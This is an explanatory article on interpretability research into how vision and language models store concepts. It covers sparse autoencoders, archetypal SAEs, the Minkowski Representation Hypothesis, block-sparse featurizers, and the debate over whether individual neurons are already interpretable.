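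The other open problem was working out which algorithm a network learns. Fel trained two tiny networks to remove the minus signs from a pair of numbers. The one with three hidden neurons learned a convoluted procedure that often failed. The one with four learned a simple procedure that worked, using two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative. A larger network can therefore contain a simpler program, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Fel asked whether training favours short programs or programs that balance length against running time, and how features relate to programs, but he had no answers. He also did not know whether large networks have a simplicity that researchers have yet to find or are, as he put it, "genuinely complex systems".

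## What has he found at Harvard and Goodfire about how models store concepts?

At Harvard, Fel used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe everything a network has learned in one large dictionary, whereas CRAFT had treated each category separately. The failures of SAEs led him to doubt their underlying assumption that each concept is a single direction in activation space.

### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

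An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a larger one. DINOv2, for example, represents each patch of a picture with 768 numbers. The SAE learns several thousand atoms, each also a list of 768 numbers, which researchers treat as candidate concepts. Its encoder uses the patch's numbers to compute a score for each atom and sets all but the highest few scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining atom by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms until the sum is close to the original activation.

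SAEs can learn from hundreds of millions of activations, but Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found them unstable. They trained the same SAE on the same data four times, changing only the random starting point, then paired the atoms from different runs to maximize their average similarity. Similarity was 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for atoms at right angles. For TopK, a standard type of SAE, the average on DINOv2 was 0.54. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear in a second run.

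Fel has also said that only about 30% of concepts match between runs, which is lower than the paper's figure. The percentage depends on how similar two atoms must be to count as the same concept, so an average can't determine it.

To address this, the team forced every atom to lie in the convex hull of real activations, meaning that it must be a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, if the activations were (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would give an atom at (3, 2). No such weights can produce (−2, 5), but an ordinary SAE could put an atom there, far from any real data.

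Learning a weight for every activation would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted the activations into 32,000 clusters and took weighted averages of the cluster centres instead. This leaves out the most extreme activations, which makes reconstruction less accurate. A relaxed version compensates by adding a correction of limited size to each atom. The table compares methods on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

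| Method | Stability between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The relaxed version is as stable as the older method and reconstructs activations almost as well as the standard SAE. But stability doesn't show that a network uses these concepts, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary concepts would be perfectly stable. Some of the stability may also arise because the team's published code starts the atoms at cluster centres, so runs that share those centres begin with the same dictionary.

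Two further tests give better evidence that the concepts are real. The first compared atoms with the directions that a classifier uses for its categories. With 32,000 atoms on a vision transformer, the average best match was 0.50 for the relaxed version and 0.29 for TopK. This advantage depended on the settings, and the relaxed version did worse than TopK on another network with only 512 atoms. The second test used collages of four objects and checked whether a single concept could signal that each object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was 94% accurate and TopK 81%. Both tests rely on categories that people already know, so they can't validate the more surprising concepts, such as one that responds to barbers but not to their clients.

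### What different tasks take from DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the strict archetypal SAE, without the added correction, to extract 32,000 concepts from DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million pictures. Using only eight concepts per patch, the SAE explained more than 88% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then measured how much each concept contributed to naming the object in a picture, outlining objects and estimating distance.

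The concepts most important for naming objects usually included one that the team called "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, this concept is active on the surroundings but not on the rabbit, and it disappears if the researchers remove the rabbit. A heat map of the concept would wrongly suggest that the model relies on the background.

The top 50 concepts for outlining objects all followed the objects' edges. The concepts for estimating distance fell into three main groups, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and to changes between sharp and blurred texture. The researchers separated these groups by editing the pictures, for example by blurring away shadows, and recording which concepts weakened. DINOv2 had learned these cues without any training on distance.

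The model also has four "registers", extra slots that belong to no particular patch. Hundreds of concepts appear only there, and those the team inspected describe properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur.

### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

The team used the same dictionary to test the linear representation hypothesis, the usual justification for SAEs. The hypothesis is that each concept is a direction, that the directions are nearly at right angles, and that only a few are active at once. A 768-dimensional space can fit only 768 directions at exact right angles, but far more at nearly right angles. A Grassmannian frame is the arrangement that keeps them as far apart as possible.

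Fel and colleagues found that the dictionary moved away from this arrangement during training. Some atoms formed tight clusters, and others came in nearly opposite pairs, such as those for white and black shirts. Three concepts, for the left, right and bottom of the picture, were active across the whole dataset.

The SAE may have caused some of the clustering, so the clustering is weak evidence that DINOv2 itself crowds its concepts together. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of each dictionary, roughly the number of dimensions its atoms spread across. It was 142 for TopK but only 6 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The DINOv2 study used the strict version, which ties the atoms even more closely to the data and so probably crowds them too.

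Other evidence didn't depend on a dictionary. Within a single picture, the activations of neighbouring patches form a smooth, low-dimensional shape, even after the researchers remove the information about position. To explain this, they proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

Here x is an activation, and each p is a point in a different region, the convex hull of a few landmarks called archetypes. Only a few of the many regions contribute to any one activation. The activation for a patch showing a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "left" in a region for position and a point near "foreground" in a region for depth. On this view, a concept is a landmark or the area around it. Pushing an activation towards "rabbit" should therefore stop having an effect once the activation gets there, whereas a concept stored as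 a direction would have no such stopping point.

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between patches. Each attention head computes a weighted average of a set of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer then adds its heads' outputs, so the result for a single picture is a sum of points from convex hulls, as the hypothesis proposes. However, a head averages different vectors for each new picture, while the hypothesis requires the same archetypes for every picture.

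The experiments are also inconclusive. The team could reconstruct a picture's patches from about ten archetypes at least as well as with the SAE, but each picture had its own archetypes, while the SAE used one dictionary for all pictures. In another test, a straight line between two activations quickly left the region where real activations lie. The team counted this in favour of the hypothesis, but a sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside. The result fits only if the two activations draw on different regions, which the hypothesis allows. Fel and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and accepted that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

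They also proved that if the hypothesis is true, nobody can recover the regions from one layer's activations alone. For example, a rectangle two units wide and one unit high is the sum of a horizontal line of length two and a vertical line of length one, but it is also the sum of a unit square and a horizontal line of length one. You can't tell from the rectangle which pair produced it. The team suggests using the attention weights and earlier layers as well.

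### How SAEs break up curved concepts

At Goodfire, Fel turned from flat-sided regions to curved shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) began *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* with Meta's language model Llama 3.1, in which the days of the week lie around a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually, so the model uses the curve.

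An SAE can represent such a loop in several ways. Ideally, the same few atoms are active all the way round, and how active each one is gives the position. Alternatively, each atom can cover its own short stretch (which the team calls shattering), or many redundant atoms can overlap (dilution). The team found mostly a diluted mixture. Reconstruction can still be accurate, but a person who looks at one atom at a time won't see the loop.

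This suggests a different explanation for the instability Fel had found at Harvard. There are many equally good ways to divide a loop into stretches, so two runs can divide it differently without either being wrong. If so, an archetypal SAE divides the loop the same way every time but still splits it into separate stretches.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with small groups of them. A block-sparse featurizer works in four steps:

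1. Turn the activation into many short lists of numbers, called blocks, with perhaps three numbers in each.
2. Calculate the length of each block, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
3. Keep the few longest blocks and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining number by its own learned direction and add up the results.

A block's length measures how strongly a concept is present, and its individual numbers give the position within that concept. The blocks (3, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 0) both have length 5, so the concept is equally strong in both but takes a different form. With one number per block, the method is essentially an SAE.

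The team first tested three versions of the method on artificial data, made by adding together points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they found the block that best signalled its presence and measured how much of the shape's contribution that block could reconstruct. The three versions had average R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a standard SAE and a practical ceiling of 0.99. The test favours blocks, because the data follow the method's assumptions and a single SAE atom can't reproduce a sphere.

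Nobody knows the true concepts in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, so the researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from listing what is active. Identifying 4 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, compared with about 110 for 12 active atoms out of 3,000. Larger blocks, however, need more bits for the numbers inside them, and the total was lowest with two to four numbers per block. When the team allowed up to 16, the average block still used only about three dimensions.

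In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to curves at certain angles. Fel and colleagues revisited this well-known result and found one block that stays active at every angle. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's output traces a closed loop. They split this loop into parts that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The part that repeats twice explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. This is a firmer check than most tests on real networks because researchers already knew that a curve's angles form a circle.

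In DINOv3, the team found a block that tracks sunlight. They rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions, and the block's length followed the true brightness whatever the object. They suspect that language and video need different units, and they don't regard blocks as universal.

### Outside tests

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), at Columbia University, tested one version of the method in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using a larger artificial dataset with 64 straight and 64 curved features. They had already tried to recover curved concepts from archetypal and other SAEs, without much success. Blocks scored an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for a standard SAE. Grouping the SAE's atoms after training, so that it could use several per shape, raised its score to 0.65 and closed much of the gap. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped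 SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the blocks' score stayed at 0.77.

However, some features still split, almost always between two blocks that captured complementary parts of the same shape. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Different features split in different runs, and each one fitted in a single block in at least one of ten runs. Blocks are thus more consistent than SAE atoms, but they still vary between runs. Some blocks also merged up to three separate straight features. This complicates the finding that concepts have two to four dimensions, because a three-dimensional block may hold one concept or three.

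Jerpelea and Ananthram proposed a partial fix. When two blocks overlap, only the stronger one is allowed to contribute to a given activation. This pushes each block to learn the whole feature, and eventually one of them permanently takes over representing it. On the dataset with related features, the fix raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. They tested it only on artificial data. When they applied the ordinary method to DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, they found most features spread over several blocks.

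Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, also found that grouping directions is not enough to gather a concept in one group. They used photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and trained some groups on DINOv3 to respond to particular categories. An AI reviewer, which didn't know which method had produced each group, compared pairs of pictures that activated the same group strongly. It found a specific shared meaning in 93% of pairs for GGF and 60% for ordinary blocks. With 4,096 groups, a single GGF group captured 43% of the difference between an object and its background, compared with 21% for an ordinary block, while overall reconstruction fell from 80% to 77%.

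Relying on labels brings back a limit of the early concept methods, in which a person had to choose the concepts. The limit is only partial, because the guided groups also did better on categories left out of the guidance. One group detected 66% of the pictures containing an object from a left-out category, compared with 57% for ordinary blocks, with about 5% false alarms for both.

### Are such decompositions needed?

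Researchers use SAEs and block-sparse featurizers on the assumption that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire and co-wrote the block-sparse paper, rejected this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The paper argues that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons, and that the last layer of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in the network's design. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

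Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs are natural extensions of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". If neurons are this legible, researchers can study the network directly instead of training a second model to approximate it. Cammarata warns that the 90% is a rough estimate that depends on how weak activations can be and still be counted, and on what counts as one job.

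Others have since reported supporting evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. All five authors, including Cammarata, also worked on the block-sparse paper. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

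Even if individual neurons are legible, a model may use too many of them to be explained that way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 38% to 22% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

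Cammarata and Fel are partly studying different things. Cammarata studies the individual neurons inside a layer, each of which adds a fixed vector to a running total. Fel decomposes that total in DINOv2 and DINOv3, after the contributions of many neurons have been mixed. Both descriptions can be right, as with the curve detectors. Each of those neurons is easy to describe on its own, but a list of them doesn't reveal that together they cover a single circle of angles.
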